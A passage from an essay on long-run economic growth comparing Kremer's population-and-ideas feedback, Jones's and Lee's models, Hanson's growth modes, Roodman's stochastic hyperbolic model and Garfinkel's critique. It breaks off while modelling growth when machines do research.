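Kremer's second test compares technology and population density across regions, rather than growth rates. When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the sea, which flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world and nearly ended contact between them. If people lived at about the same density everywhere, the larger regions started with more inventors. By 1500, just after Columbus had restored contact, those larger regions should have had better technology and more people per square kilometre.

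| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | the most advanced overall |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and spear-throwers |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | hunting and gathering, without either |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | inhabitants had died out |

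The regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. Kremer calculates that if size made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions and 1 in 120 for all five.

Those odds compare size only with chance, which is not the main rival explanation. Jared Diamond, whose work Ashraf and Galor draw on, argued that societies gained a head start where they had wild plants and animals suitable for farming. If the Old World had the most useful species and Australia almost none, the regions could have ended up in the same order even with equal populations, so the 1-in-120 figure would support his theory just as well.

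The two smallest cases are also weaker evidence than they seem. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off, which shows that a tiny group is fragile but is little evidence of how fast it invented things. Tasmanians once made bone tools and then lost the skill, which suggests that small groups have trouble keeping knowledge, a different process from having few inventors. Estimates of Tasmania's population density range from below Australia's figure to well above it, though Kremer notes that more than half of Australia is desert. If only the Old World, the Americas and Australia are informative, there is a one in six chance of getting the right order by luck.

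Kremer also tried to predict the densities themselves. He assumed the same starting density everywhere and chose the constant (σν/d in the equation above) that gives the Old World its actual density in 1500. The model then correctly predicts almost no change in Australia and Tasmania. But it predicts only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimate in the table, and the constant is more than six times as large as the one in his regressions. The model is also extremely sensitive to the constant, because 1500 is close to the date at which the Old World's predicted population becomes infinite. Raising the constant by 1 percent would move that date to about 40 years before Columbus's time.

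Some of the gap could come from poor data. If the world had 10 million people in 10,000 BCE and sub-Saharan Africa counts as a separate region, the prediction for the Americas rises to about 0.2.

Britain and Japan give more informal support. Britain fell behind the continent after the sea separated them around 5500 BCE. Immigrants brought farming around 4000 BCE and metalworking around 2300 BCE. In Japan, too, more advanced technology arrived with immigrants from the mainland. These cases make it plausible that isolation from a large pool of inventors holds a society back, but they don't show that the flow of ideas is proportional to the size of the pool.

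### When the feedback is strong enough

Setting φ to 1 is the assumption that Jones rejected for the modern economy, because growth did not rise with the number of researchers. Kremer therefore also worked out the prediction for other values. If new ideas per year equal ν × P^λ × A^φ, and income stays at its Malthusian level, then

growth rate of population is proportional to P^(λ − d(1−φ)/σ)

With σ and λ equal to 1, φ equal to 0 and d equal to a third, the power is two thirds, so a population eight times as large grows four times as fast. This acceleration is weaker than in the simple model, but the two would be hard to distinguish in the data.

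For population growth to accelerate at all, the power has to be positive, which requires

σλ ÷ (1−φ) > d

With λ equal to 1, this is the condition under which population growth raises wages in the Nordhaus model. The left side is Jones's γ, and the right side, d, is the loss from having less land per person. Suppose the population doubles and researchers have time to produce the extra ideas this makes possible. If γ is larger than d, output more than doubles on the same amount of land. Economists call this increasing returns to people and ideas together. If γ is smaller than d, the loss from crowding outweighs the gain from new ideas, and each increase in population makes the next one slower.

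The condition is harder to satisfy than one would expect from Kremer's good fit. In the American accounts γ is about a third, and Kremer also puts land's share of output at a third, a figure he calls generous. With γ and d both at a third, the power is zero, and population would have grown at a constant rate.

Kremer avoided this problem by assuming that productivity growth of 2 percent a year, with population growth of 1 percent, could continue indefinitely. To match both this assumption and the historical record, he needed a φ of 0.4 and a λ of 1.2, which makes γ equal to 2. But on Jones's accounting, most modern growth is temporary, and γ is about a sixth of Kremer's value.

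There are ways to reconcile the two. The studies of immigration to the United States and of resettlement in West Germany gave values of γ near 1, which would be large enough. Land's share may also be less than a third. If it is a tenth, and machines and other capital grow along with output, d falls to about a seventh. With λ equal to 1 and γ still at a third, population growth would then rise with population to the power 0.57. But a tenth seems low for a farming economy. The share of people who spent time on invention may also have increased, in which case a larger population was not the only reason for the acceleration.

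### Lee's solvable version

The economist and demographer Ronald Lee published a model of the same feedback five years before Kremer, in *Induced Population Growth and Induced Technological Progress* (1988). He started from Ester Boserup's argument that crowding forces people to adopt better methods. Kremer doubts Boserup's argument because it implies that people should have tried less hard to invent as they grew richer, while over most of history income and invention rose together.

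The motive makes little difference to the mathematics. In Lee's model, the growth rate of technology rises with the logarithm of population, and the growth rate of population rises with the logarithm of income. Both equations are linear in logarithms, so they have an exact solution even though population takes time to adjust. On the accelerating path, the population growth rate eventually grows at a constant percentage rate. The feedback between people and ideas therefore keeps speeding up growth, but population stays finite at every date, as on the slower of Ord's superexponential paths.

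Lee's model lets population move away from its Malthusian level, so it can also show how extra people affect income. At first they make everyone poorer because they share the same land, and this can last for several centuries. But their additional ideas accumulate, and eventually income is higher than it would have been without them.

### How rising income ends the feedback

Kremer's simple model keeps income constant, which cannot be right for the last two centuries. He improves it by dropping the assumption that population adjusts immediately. For population to grow by 0.05 percent a year, income needs to be only slightly above the level at which population stays constant. For it to grow by 0.5 percent, more children have to survive, so people have to be noticeably better off. Population can therefore keep up with accelerating progress only if income rises too. This means that Malthusian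 growth slowly raises living standards even before anything breaks the link between income and population. De Long's estimates show this pattern but cannot confirm it, because he derived income from population growth.

The link breaks because people in richer countries have fewer children, a change known as the demographic transition. Economists have proposed several reasons. When wages rise, parents give up more income for the time they spend on children, especially where women's wages rise relative to men's. Parents may also choose to educate a few children well, and may rely less on children for support in old age.

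If population growth rises with income up to some level and falls beyond it, there is a maximum rate at which population can grow. Once ideas raise output faster than that, income per person starts to climb quickly. Higher income then reduces births, which slows population growth and raises income per person further. Researchers still produce ideas, and ideas still raise output, but higher output no longer produces more researchers.

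A single model with fixed parameters thus produces millennia of slow growth, an acceleration, a rapid rise in income and then a fall in population growth. It also explains why von Foerster's curve failed when it did. Population growth began to fall because people had grown richer, not because they ran out of food, as a purely Malthusian forecast would have suggested.

As in the models that take population growth as given, income keeps growing after population levels off if φ is 1, but eventually stops growing if φ is below 1. Past increases in the number of researchers take time to have their full effect on technology, so technology may keep accelerating for a while after population growth has peaked.

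### Jones's model of the Industrial Revolution

Jones put all these pieces together in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001), which also gives inventors a reason to invent. The model keeps the idea production function of his earlier work and adds land to the output equation:

output = A^σ × production workers^(1−d) × land^d

Population growth now depends on births and deaths:

growth rate of population = birth rate − death rate

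In Jones's model, the death rate falls as people consume more, and the birth rate depends on how parents divide their time between working and raising children. Very poor parents need nearly all their working time to reach a minimum level of consumption, so a higher wage frees time for them to raise more children. Once parents are comfortably above that minimum, the main effect of a higher wage is that they give up more income for each hour spent on children, so they have fewer. Jones therefore derives both the Malthusian link and its end from the same preferences, whereas Kremer had assumed that population growth rises and then falls with income.

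The number of researchers depends on the share of output that inventors receive. If production workers get the rest, and people move between the two jobs until both pay the same, the share of workers who do research equals the share of output paid to inventors. Inventors receive a small share if anyone can copy their inventions for free, so few people do research. Patents, prizes and public salaries raise the inventors' share.

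The model is too complicated to solve exactly, so Jones simulated it, choosing parameters to match the broad record of population and consumption. In the simulation, population rises slowly and consumption hardly changes for thousands of years, and then both accelerate. Population growth peaks and declines as births fall, while consumption per person keeps rising, and the economy gradually approaches the semi-endogenous growth path of Jones's earlier model.

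In Jones's simulation, the feedback between people and ideas accounts for the long acceleration, but Jones found that the most important single factor in the transition to modern growth was an increase in the share of output paid to inventors. If that share stays at its old level, the simulated takeoff still happens, but centuries later.

Kremer's equation shows why the share of people working on new ideas has such a large effect on the timing of growth. At his estimated slope, population takes about 330 years to grow from 425 million, its level in 1500, to 1.6 billion, its level in 1900. The actual rise took 400 years. With λ equal to 1, halving the research share would have doubled the predicted time to about 660 years. A larger research share has a greater effect in the Malthusian phase than in the modern economy because the extra ideas support more people, who produce further ideas.

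The importance of the inventors' share is harder to confirm because nobody recorded what fraction of output went to inventors in 1500 or 1700. Modellers have to assume its path or estimate it by fitting the model to other data. They can produce a burst of growth around 1800 with a higher share, a more productive research process (a higher ν) or a cluster of related discoveries, and population and income data look similar in all three cases. Jones's result shows that better rewards for inventors *could* have had an effect of the right size.

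In the model, the Industrial Revolution was inevitable if γ is greater than d and some people always do research. Institutions affect only its timing. But this result assumes that people never lose ideas. A small population that forgets skills faster than it finds new ones, as Tasmanians may have done for a time, can stay poor indefinitely or die out. Kremer thought this possibility mattered little for the world as a whole.

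### Did better technology lead to more people?

Kremer assumes the Malthusian half of the feedback in his regressions, and Ashraf and Galor test it by comparing countries. If Malthus was right, places with better land or technology should have had denser populations before the Industrial Revolution, but their people should not have been richer.

Ashraf and Galor measure technology mainly by how long ago a country's inhabitants took up farming, since countries that farmed early tended to have more advanced writing, transport and metalwork later. Across 147 countries in 1500, population density was 1.1 percent higher where the history of farming was 1 percent longer, and about 0.6 percent higher where land was 1 percent more productive. The results for the years 1 and 1000 were similar.

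An early start to farming and a dense population might share a hidden cause. To deal with this, Ashraf and Galor used only the differences in farming history that they could predict from the number of wild species suitable for domestication. The estimated effect of a 1 percent longer farming history on population density roughly doubled, to 2.1 percent.

Income data exist for far fewer countries, only 31 for the year 1500. Among those 31, a 1 percent longer history of farming was associated with 1.3 percent higher population density but only 0.16 percent higher income. More productive land raised income even less. Neither income effect was statistically distinguishable from zero.

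Malthus's theory predicts this contrast, but the data make it less convincing. If Maddison, who estimated the incomes, put countries with different technology near his $400 floor because he knew little about any of them, income would appear not to respond to technology even if it did. Ashraf and Galor acknowledge that a Malthusian outlook may have shaped the figures. They report that Maddison denied this, and they repeat the tests with more weight on countries with better income data. Most effects remain insignificant, though a small positive one appears for the year 1000.

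Where McEvedy and Jones inferred population from how many people an economy could feed, they assumed that better technology goes with denser population, so those figures are not independent evidence of the link.

Even with perfect data, a sample of 31 countries is too small to rule out any effect of technology on income. The estimate for 1500 is uncertain enough that doubling the length of a country's farming history might have raised its income by a third. It is therefore safer to assume that most of the gains from technology went into population than that all of them did. This weaker assumption is enough to produce the feedback between population and ideas, and it is consistent with the English evidence that population responded to wages, but slowly.

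### Did more people lead to more invention?

The claim that more people produce more ideas is more doubtful. China and India had enormous populations, yet they contributed few new technologies for much of the modern period. Kremer replies that people may invent less when they are poor, and that crowding can make them poor. For extra people to reduce the *total* number of inventions, each person's chance of inventing would have to rise faster than the cube of income if land's share is a third. If the model includes capital and land's share is a tenth, it would have to rise faster than the seventh power.

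He also argues that a weak relation across countries is compatible with a strong one over time. At any one time, a densely populated country may be poor because its people have more children at a given income. Over the centuries, though, population grew because technology improved, so income did not have to fall.

Postwar productivity growth rules out the simplest version of the objection that technology speeds up by itself, with each invention making the next one easier and population merely following. To reproduce the historical record without any effect of population, φ would have to be about 4, and a doubling of technology would then multiply its growth rate by eight. Productivity has roughly doubled since the Second World War without any such acceleration. Kremer admits that φ might have been high in the past and fallen recently, or that a series of separate historical events might explain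 the record, but he considers both less plausible than a model in which invention requires people.

Lee argued that long historical records make the effects of population easier to see, because over centuries these effects have time to emerge from short-lived disturbances, and because education, investment and other sources of change were weaker in the past. He compared this approach to a drunk looking for a lost coin under the lamppost because the light is better there. His 1988 model suggests that even centuries may not be enough. When population rises for some outside reason, crowding lowers income long before the additional ideas raise it, so the benefit is hard to detect even in swings that last 500 years.

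English data offer a rough check on the equation. In Kremer's data, world population was 360 million in 1300 and 545 million in 1600. With σ = 1 and d = 1/3, his slope implies that productivity grew by about 0.06 percent a year in 1300 and 0.1 percent a year in 1600. Bouscasse and colleagues found no English productivity growth before 1590 and about 0.2 percent a year after 1600. The predicted rate for 1300 is small enough to be hard to detect, but the measured rate after 1600 is twice the predicted one. England was only one country, and it may have been adopting other countries' ideas unusually quickly. Even so, a 50 percent increase in world population can explain only part of the change in England's productivity growth.

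## One accelerating process or a few separate jumps

A feedback loop between people and ideas would have sped up growth gradually over thousands of years. But world output could also have grown at one slow rate for most of that time, then moved to a much faster one in the few centuries around 1800. Both accounts fit the contrast between modern and pre-modern growth, but they lead to different forecasts. If a feedback loop caused the acceleration and was later interrupted, growth could speed up again once the interruption ends. If the acceleration came from a few separate revolutions, such as farming and industry, it is much harder to predict whether another will follow.

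### Von Foerster's population formula

*Doomsday*, a 1960 article in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, is the best-known attempt to fit one accelerating curve to the record, and also the best-known failure. It starts from exponential growth, which needs no contact between people. If two villages each grow by 1 percent a year, their combined population also grows by 1 percent, even if they never meet. Once people affect one another, the size of the population matters. Competition for food makes a larger population grow more slowly, and copying one another's inventions makes it grow faster. *Doomsday* therefore lets the growth rate depend on the level of population, as in g = s·Y^B with population in place of output.

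Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that they used 24 published estimates of world population, for dates from the year 0 to 1958, and found a B of about 1, so population doubles each time the number of years left until it becomes infinite falls by half. The formula gave 2.7 billion people for 1960, when 67 years were left. It therefore implied about 5.4 billion in 1993, 10.8 billion in 2010 and 21.6 billion in 2018.

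The forecast was fairly accurate for more than thirty years. In 1994, halfway to the date, the world had slightly more people than the formula predicted. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the departure from the curve to around 2000, and by 2010 there were about 7 billion people.

Yet population growth had peaked in 1968, at 2.1 percent. The formula implied 1.7 percent that year, so population rose above the formula's prediction and took decades to fall back to it. A chart of levels can follow an accelerating curve for a generation after the acceleration has ended, which is a reason to look at growth rates instead.

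Korotayev, who studies such curves over the whole history of life, thinks the date at which the curve reaches infinity more likely marks a turning point, after which change gradually slows. Population roughly followed this pattern, although its turning point came 58 years before that date.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson tried the opposite approach and described history as a few periods of constant growth. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) uses De Long's preferred series for world output. For the time before 10,000 BCE, Hanson substituted newer population estimates, based partly on genetics, that begin with about 10,000 people two million years ago. This gave him 54 data points.

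He first fitted a sum of four exponentials. In such a sum, a small, fast-growing part of the economy can go unnoticed for a long time before it dominates. Suppose a sector of size 1,000 grows by 0.1 percent a year and a sector of size 1 grows by 1 percent. The small sector overtakes the large one after about 770 years, and total growth then rises towards 1 percent, even though each sector grows at a constant rate.

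The sum missed the data by 1.8 percent on average. The best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004, missed by 10 percent. But we should expect the sum to fit better, because it has eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has only two or three.

One of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no recognisable kind of economy. Hanson therefore preferred a version that fitted about equally well, with three modes and an extra parameter for how gradually each mode replaces the last.

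| Mode | Doubling time | Year it began to dominate | Doublings of output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

Farming output doubled about 250 times as fast as hunting output, and industrial output about 140 times as fast as farming output. If the next growth mode were faster by a similar factor, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. When Hanson also included the growth of animal brains over the last 550 million years as an earlier mode, he got a third ratio and a doubling time of 2.1 weeks.

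The timing is much less definite. If each mode lasts for a similar number of its own doublings, the next would begin around 2067 or 2075 based on hunting and farming, or around 2120 based on brains. If each mode instead multiplies world output by a similar factor, the next should have begun in 1976 or 1996. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson concludes only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days.

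Hanson checked the method by fitting it to data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. The four-term sum predicted a 35-fold increase in output, close to the 37-fold increase in De Long's preferred series. The three-mode version, which Hanson preferred, predicted only a 22-fold increase. The 37-fold figure is partly an assumption, because De Long's adjustment for new kinds of goods roughly doubles growth over a century.

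A more basic weakness is that the forecast multiplies a growth rate the world economy has never reached by a ratio drawn from two economic transitions. That rate, a doubling every 6.3 years, is almost 12 percent a year. Hanson expected the industrial mode to become the larger part of the economy around 2020, yet world output still grows by little more than 3 percent a year.

Hanson's explanation also makes the jumps less separate than they seem, because growth makes the next one more likely. A faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, or a larger economy may have more chances to discover one. Day and Walter, in *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, built a formal model of this general type, in which population, technology and social infrastructure pass through phases. The economy in their model can switch to a new phase or collapse, so growth need not always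 speed up from one phase to the next.

### Roodman's model with random shocks

Von Foerster and Hanson both drew a smooth curve and treated the gaps between it and the data as errors. But a plague that kills a third of the population is part of history, and it affects growth for centuries. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, builds such events into the equation:

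growth rate = s·Y^B + δ + random shock

Here δ (delta) is a steady gain or loss that does not depend on the size of the economy. Shocks occur continually, and their effects last because output continues from the level they leave it at. Roodman's preferred estimate of B, for world output since 10,000 BCE, is 0.55. With that value, a disaster that halves output also cuts the first term of the equation by about a third, so growth is slower afterward.

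The estimate has a standard error of 0.05. If the equation is right, this rules out both constant exponential growth and the B of 1 that von Foerster and Kremer found for population.

To see how much luck matters, Roodman ran the fitted model forward from 10,000 BCE many times. In one of twenty sample runs, output exploded by 3000 BCE, and in some others it had still not exploded by 5000 CE. The median explosion date was 1527. When he started the runs from actual output in 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way.

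Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible without making it inevitable, but under the equation, the chance that output never explodes, starting from 2019, is about 1 in 10^69. That figure assumes the equation is correct, so it doesn't measure how confident anyone should be that output will explode.

The fit looks excellent on a chart that spaces the years before 2047 logarithmically, where world output lies close to a straight line and the farming and industrial revolutions become small ripples. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) plots doubling times in a similar way, counting back from 2020, and also finds a nearly straight line for most of history. Such charts require choosing a reference date near the present, and Slate Star Codex calls its choice of 2020 arbitrary.

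Most of actual history also falls between the 40th and 60th percentiles of Roodman's simulated paths. But he estimated the model from the same history. And the simulated takeoffs are spread over thousands of years, so even the middle fifth of the paths allows a lot of error.

He also ran a stricter test, fitting the model to the data up to one date and using it to predict the next observation. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions. The observations for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to predict them included the start of the industrial takeoff. If the model were correct, three particular observations in a row would all be above the 90th percentile only one time in a thousand.

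The last four observations, all since 1990, were low instead. Roodman concludes that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history implies. So there is something close to a jump even in the most careful version of the continuous account.

### How the model treats the recent slowdown

In Roodman's model, past growth affects the forecast only through the current level of output. Given the 2019 level of $73.6 trillion, the slow growth of the preceding decades has no further effect. Without the shocks and δ, a B of 0.55 and an infinity in 2047 imply growth of about 6.5 percent in 2019 and a doubling of output by 2028. The latest doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

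The same simplified path has output about 70 percent higher in 2026 than in 2019, while growth of a little over 3 percent a year would make it only about a quarter higher. The forecast of 2047 therefore requires growth to return immediately to roughly twice its recent rate.

Davidson's main reservation about the model is that each new shock is independent of the last, whereas growth that has been surprisingly slow for several decades will probably stay slow for some time. Davidson built an alternative that starts from the current growth rate and changes it by amounts drawn from history. In this version, explosive growth comes decades later but still has a substantial chance of happening this century.

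### Why Roodman reads the infinity as instability

Roodman takes the infinity in 2047 as a sign that the world economy tends to move away from steady growth, either upwards or downwards, and not as a forecast. He bases this interpretation on a model with several inputs.

Suppose the economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation can add four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

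Solow avoided this result by assuming that labour and technology grow at fixed rates, whatever the economy produces. Roodman finds that if all the inputs depend on output, the economy almost never grows steadily, and its inputs either explode or decay towards zero. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that a realistic model of long-run growth will be unstable, and that a model with a stable path has probably left out something important.

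This model's weak point is its assumption that higher output always produces more workers, which has not been true since the demographic transition. Without that link, investment in technology could still cause explosive growth, but only under stronger assumptions about how easily research produces ideas.

Roodman replies that steady growth is also hard to explain. American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet growth in output per person hardly changed. Jones can explain this by a rising share of workers doing research, but then steady American growth is a temporary result of offsetting changes. On either view, 150 years of steady growth does not show that the economy is stable.

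### Garfinkel's case against a long acceleration

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) tests what he calls the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis. It holds that the world economy's growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the economy's size from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century.

He first questions the quality of the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. If so, Kremer's many data points for that period contain very little information.

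Garfinkel then argues that the figures do not show the pattern even if one accepts them. He fitted the equation growth rate = a × population^b to the data from 10,000 BCE onwards, adding one date at a time. Until the data reached about 1750, b was not significantly above 0, the value for constant exponential growth, but it was significantly below 1. With data up to 1700, it was between about −0.2 and 0.5. When he gave longer periods more weight, b was above 0, but mostly because of one observation, for 10,000 to 5000 BCE.

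Including the modern data does not help, in his view, because everyone agrees that growth rose around the Industrial Revolution. If population did not grow at all before 1700 and then grew at a constant 2 percent a year, the regression would still find that growth rises with size. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates rise roughly linearly with the size of the economy, but for the same reason this cannot show that the process was continuous. The paper also uses a series that De Long calculated from population.

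Finally, Garfinkel found that more recent estimates of one parameter in Kremer's theory can make the predicted acceleration disappear. He also thinks the theory exaggerates the role of invention before 1800. Much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 seems to have come from new crops, land reclamation and wider markets.

Garfinkel concludes that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration, and that history therefore gives less reason to expect another acceleration. He says we know little about growth before 1500, but he doesn't claim that it was constant.

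### The replies to Garfinkel

Roodman mainly objects that Garfinkel usually tests whether B equals 1, when the important question is whether B is above 0. A B of 0.55 also leads to infinity, so rejecting B = 1 does not rule out accelerating growth. Garfinkel accepted this criticism.

It does not settle the dispute, though. The range of Garfinkel's estimate for the period up to 1700 includes 0, and its upper end is slightly below Roodman's 0.55. Roodman's stronger objection is that Garfinkel's regressions treat a shock in one period as if it had no effect on the next, so their margins of error may be wrong. Neither method can make up for information missing from the population figures.

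Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued in the discussion of Garfinkel's post that removing the bad data weakens both sides. The estimates for the years 1 to 1500 suggest faster growth than in the preceding ten thousand years, which supports a long acceleration, but slower growth than a smooth acceleration would predict.

He shows that the evidence for acceleration depends heavily on how much population grew after the year 1. If it grew fivefold between 1 and 1700, the same rate would have produced about a 13,000-fold increase over the previous 10,000 years. The estimates in McEvedy and Jones's atlas imply an increase of only about 42-fold, so growth must have accelerated. But if population only doubled between 1 and 1500, a constant rate implies about a 100-fold increase over the earlier period, which such rough data can hardly rule out.

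Christiano also points out that growth rose over several centuries after 1500, the period with the best data. A sudden switch between two constant rates does not fit this pattern well. Garfinkel answers that a transition can take centuries, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas gave population an unusual boost during this one. Both replies are plausible, but a theory that allows a transition to take any length of time and follow any path is hard to test.

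Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems fair for the record as a whole, but the record is most ambiguous in the period that matters most for deciding between one accelerating process and a few separate jumps.

### Archaeological evidence of separate jumps

Researchers can partly avoid relying on the atlas by using radiocarbon dates. Archaeologists count dated remains from each period, correct for the loss of older material, and take a rising count as a sign of rising population. Many of the series Garfinkel looked at show a burst of growth when intensive farming began in a region, followed by level or falling numbers. This looks more like a jump than a gradual acceleration.

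Christiano doubts that the counts can track population while people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. He also suspects that researchers may date the start of intensive farming by the burst itself. Garfinkel thinks there is about a one in three chance that such data are essentially useless for this question.

Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, found no jump. In their data, early farming societies in Europe grew at the same rate as foraging societies in North America at the time. If this is right, the first revolution in Hanson's sequence did not raise the growth rate, at least in Europe. The result does not support a population feedback either, unless the two populations happened to be about the same size.

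The genetic evidence for a fivefold rise in growth after farming began is also less direct than it seems. The studies behind it estimate "effective" population size, which depends on genetic diversity. A commenter on Garfinkel's post points out that if one group with better technology replaced another, diversity could fall while the number of people rose.

### Models with a change of regime

In "Malthus to Solow" (2002), Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott show how growth can jump without invention speeding up. In their model, people can make the same good with an older method that needs land, labour and capital, or with an industrial method that needs only labour and capital. Both methods improve at constant rates from the start, but the industrial method is at first so unproductive that nobody uses it.

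Suppose the industrial method starts at a tenth of the productivity it needs to be worth using and improves by 1 percent a year. For about 230 years, its progress has no effect on output. Then firms begin to adopt it, and workers and capital move out of farming. Because land no longer limits production, a larger population stops pushing income down. Growth in income per person rises from near zero to a modern rate and then stays constant.

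The model explains little about why the industrial method improves, because the rate of improvement is an assumption. It does show that a long stagnation can end suddenly without any sign in the earlier output data, so someone extrapolating growth from those data would have missed the change.

Oded Galor and David Weil (2000) combine a gradual feedback with a threshold, in what Roodman describes as perhaps the most comprehensive theory of the whole transition. As in Kremer's model, a larger population produces faster technological progress. When progress is slow, education brings little benefit, and parents spend any extra income on having more children. Once technology changes fast enough, parents start to pay for schooling because educated people cope better with the change.

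Educated people also improve technology faster, which makes education still more valuable. This second feedback causes a rapid takeoff. Eventually parents choose fewer, better-educated children, and population growth falls. The slow growth of population was necessary for the takeoff, but the takeoff is much sharper than anything before it and ends the old relationship between population and growth.

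### Institutions, energy and scientific culture

Economic historians mostly explain the Industrial Revolution by something that changed in Britain or north-western Europe. Robert Allen emphasises prices. He argues that expanding trade raised English wages while coal was unusually cheap, so inventing machines that replaced workers with fuel was profitable in England but not elsewhere. Manufacturing and trade also encouraged literacy. Once people had learned to develop such machines, innovation could sustain itself and spread to other countries.

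Joel Mokyr puts more weight on the growth of useful knowledge and on a culture that valued it. Other historians point to Europe's political divisions, which let rival states try different institutions and copy the successful ones. Limited energy may also have been a barrier. Before coal-powered machinery, most work depended on the food people and animals ate or the fuel people could burn, which limited how much each worker could produce.

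Garfinkel finds these accounts persuasive because the revolution was so local. China had about thirty times as many people as Britain, but by most accounts made little technological progress in the same period. If larger populations produce more ideas, it is odd that the breakthrough came from such a small country. He also cites North and South Korea, whose different institutions have made their growth rates differ by as much as a factor of ten.

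The Korean comparison shows that bad institutions can stop a country from adopting existing technology, but not that institutions set the pace at the frontier. Britain is better evidence of that, but it is one case. Christiano argues that random variation in Roodman's model amounts to several centuries of difference in timing at that stage, so the model could easily allow Britain to industrialise first and China to follow some centuries later without outside help. Most historians Garfinkel read doubt that China was on such a path.

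Roodman adds that economists' measure of technology already includes institutions and culture, since it covers everything that affects how much people produce from given inputs. More people may form more societies, try more arrangements and copy the best. But counting institutions and culture as technology makes the theory harder to distinguish from its rivals, because almost any cause of growth then counts as an idea.

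In the same discussion, the economic historian Anton Howes suggested that the contrast may be partly one of scale. Each invention gives a finite boost that fades as adoption spreads, and growth looks smooth when many such boosts overlap. A boost also matters more in a larger industry. A great improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have affected total output, because most people farmed.

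### What would distinguish the accounts

Better population estimates for the farming era would allow the most direct test. In the atlas, population rises from 7 million in 4000 BCE to 425 million in 1500. With a B of 0.55, the population growth rate should have risen almost tenfold over that time. If farming and industry were separate modes, the rate should have stayed roughly the same apart from disasters and recoveries. A difference that large would be visible even in fairly rough data, provided researchers had not assumed a growth path when making the estimates.

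Data on productivity within each industry would help to distinguish Hansen and Prescott's model from one based on ideas. In their model, farming and industry each improve at a constant rate and only the mix changes. If growth feeds back through ideas, progress within farming should speed up too. Allen estimates that English farm productivity rose by 162 percent between 1500 and 1850, which implies growth of about 0.28 percent a year. With land's share at a third, world population growth between 1000 and 1500 implies progress of only about 0.03 percent a year. The comparison is imperfect because the first figure covers only England, but it counts against the simplest version of the two-method model.

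In Galor and Weil's model, faster technological change raises the value of schooling before fertility falls, and the increase in schooling then speeds up technology further. If productivity took off in places where schooling had not increased, more schooling could not have caused the takeoff there.

Recent growth counts against the idea that the old accelerating process is still running. World output has more than quadrupled since 1975, while its growth rate has fallen. A model with constant industrial growth fits this better than one with a rising rate. Someone who believes in the feedback can reply that falling birth rates broke the link between higher output and more researchers. Unlike a one-off change of regime, that explanation implies that growth would accelerate again if something restored the link, perhaps machines that do research.

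Even if growth has come in separate jumps, the chance of another depends on whether we count jumps per year or per doubling of world output. The two usual candidates, farming and industry, both came within about 12,000 years, an average of one every 6,000 years. At that rate, the chance of a jump in the next century is less than 2 percent. But world output has doubled only about 15 or 16 times since 10,000 BCE, which is about one jump every eight doublings. At 3 percent growth, the economy doubles about four times in a century, which puts the chance at around 40 percent. Two jumps are too few to show which measure is better.

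## What happens if machines do the research

The demographic transition ended the old feedback, because higher output no longer led to more people who could find ideas. But higher output still leads to more machines. If machines could find ideas, economic growth would once again increase the number of researchers.

Davidson puts this in terms of accumulable inputs, whose stock rises when output rises. Since the late nineteenth century, only capital and technology have been accumulable, and the returns to those two were too weak for growth to accelerate. Automation could strengthen those returns by letting capital do work that only people could do before.

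### When machines do the research and people still make goods

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out what this would do to growth in "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2019), which treats AI as the latest form of automation. In one of their examples, capital does some of the tasks in making goods and some of the tasks in research. A simple version gives it all of the research:

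output = A^σ × K^α × L^(1−α)

new ideas per year = ν × K^λ × A^φ

Here K is capital, α measures how strongly output responds to capital, and L is the constant number of workers. A fixed share of output goes into new capital. The second equation is Jones's idea production function with machines in place of people.

Suppose the stock of ideas rises by 1 percent, with σ and λ equal to 1, φ equal to −2 and α equal to a third. Output rises by 1 percent, and some of the extra output is invested in more capital. That raises output again by a third as much, and so on, until capital is σ/(1−α) percent higher, here 1.5 percent. More capital means more research, but ideas get harder to find as the stock grows, so each extra 1 percent of capital eventually raises the stock of ideas by only λ/(1−φ) percent, here a third of a percent. The original 1 percent rise in ideas therefore leads to a further rise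 of half a percent, then another quarter of a percent, and the gains shrink toward zero.

For growth to accelerate, each round has to be larger than the one before:

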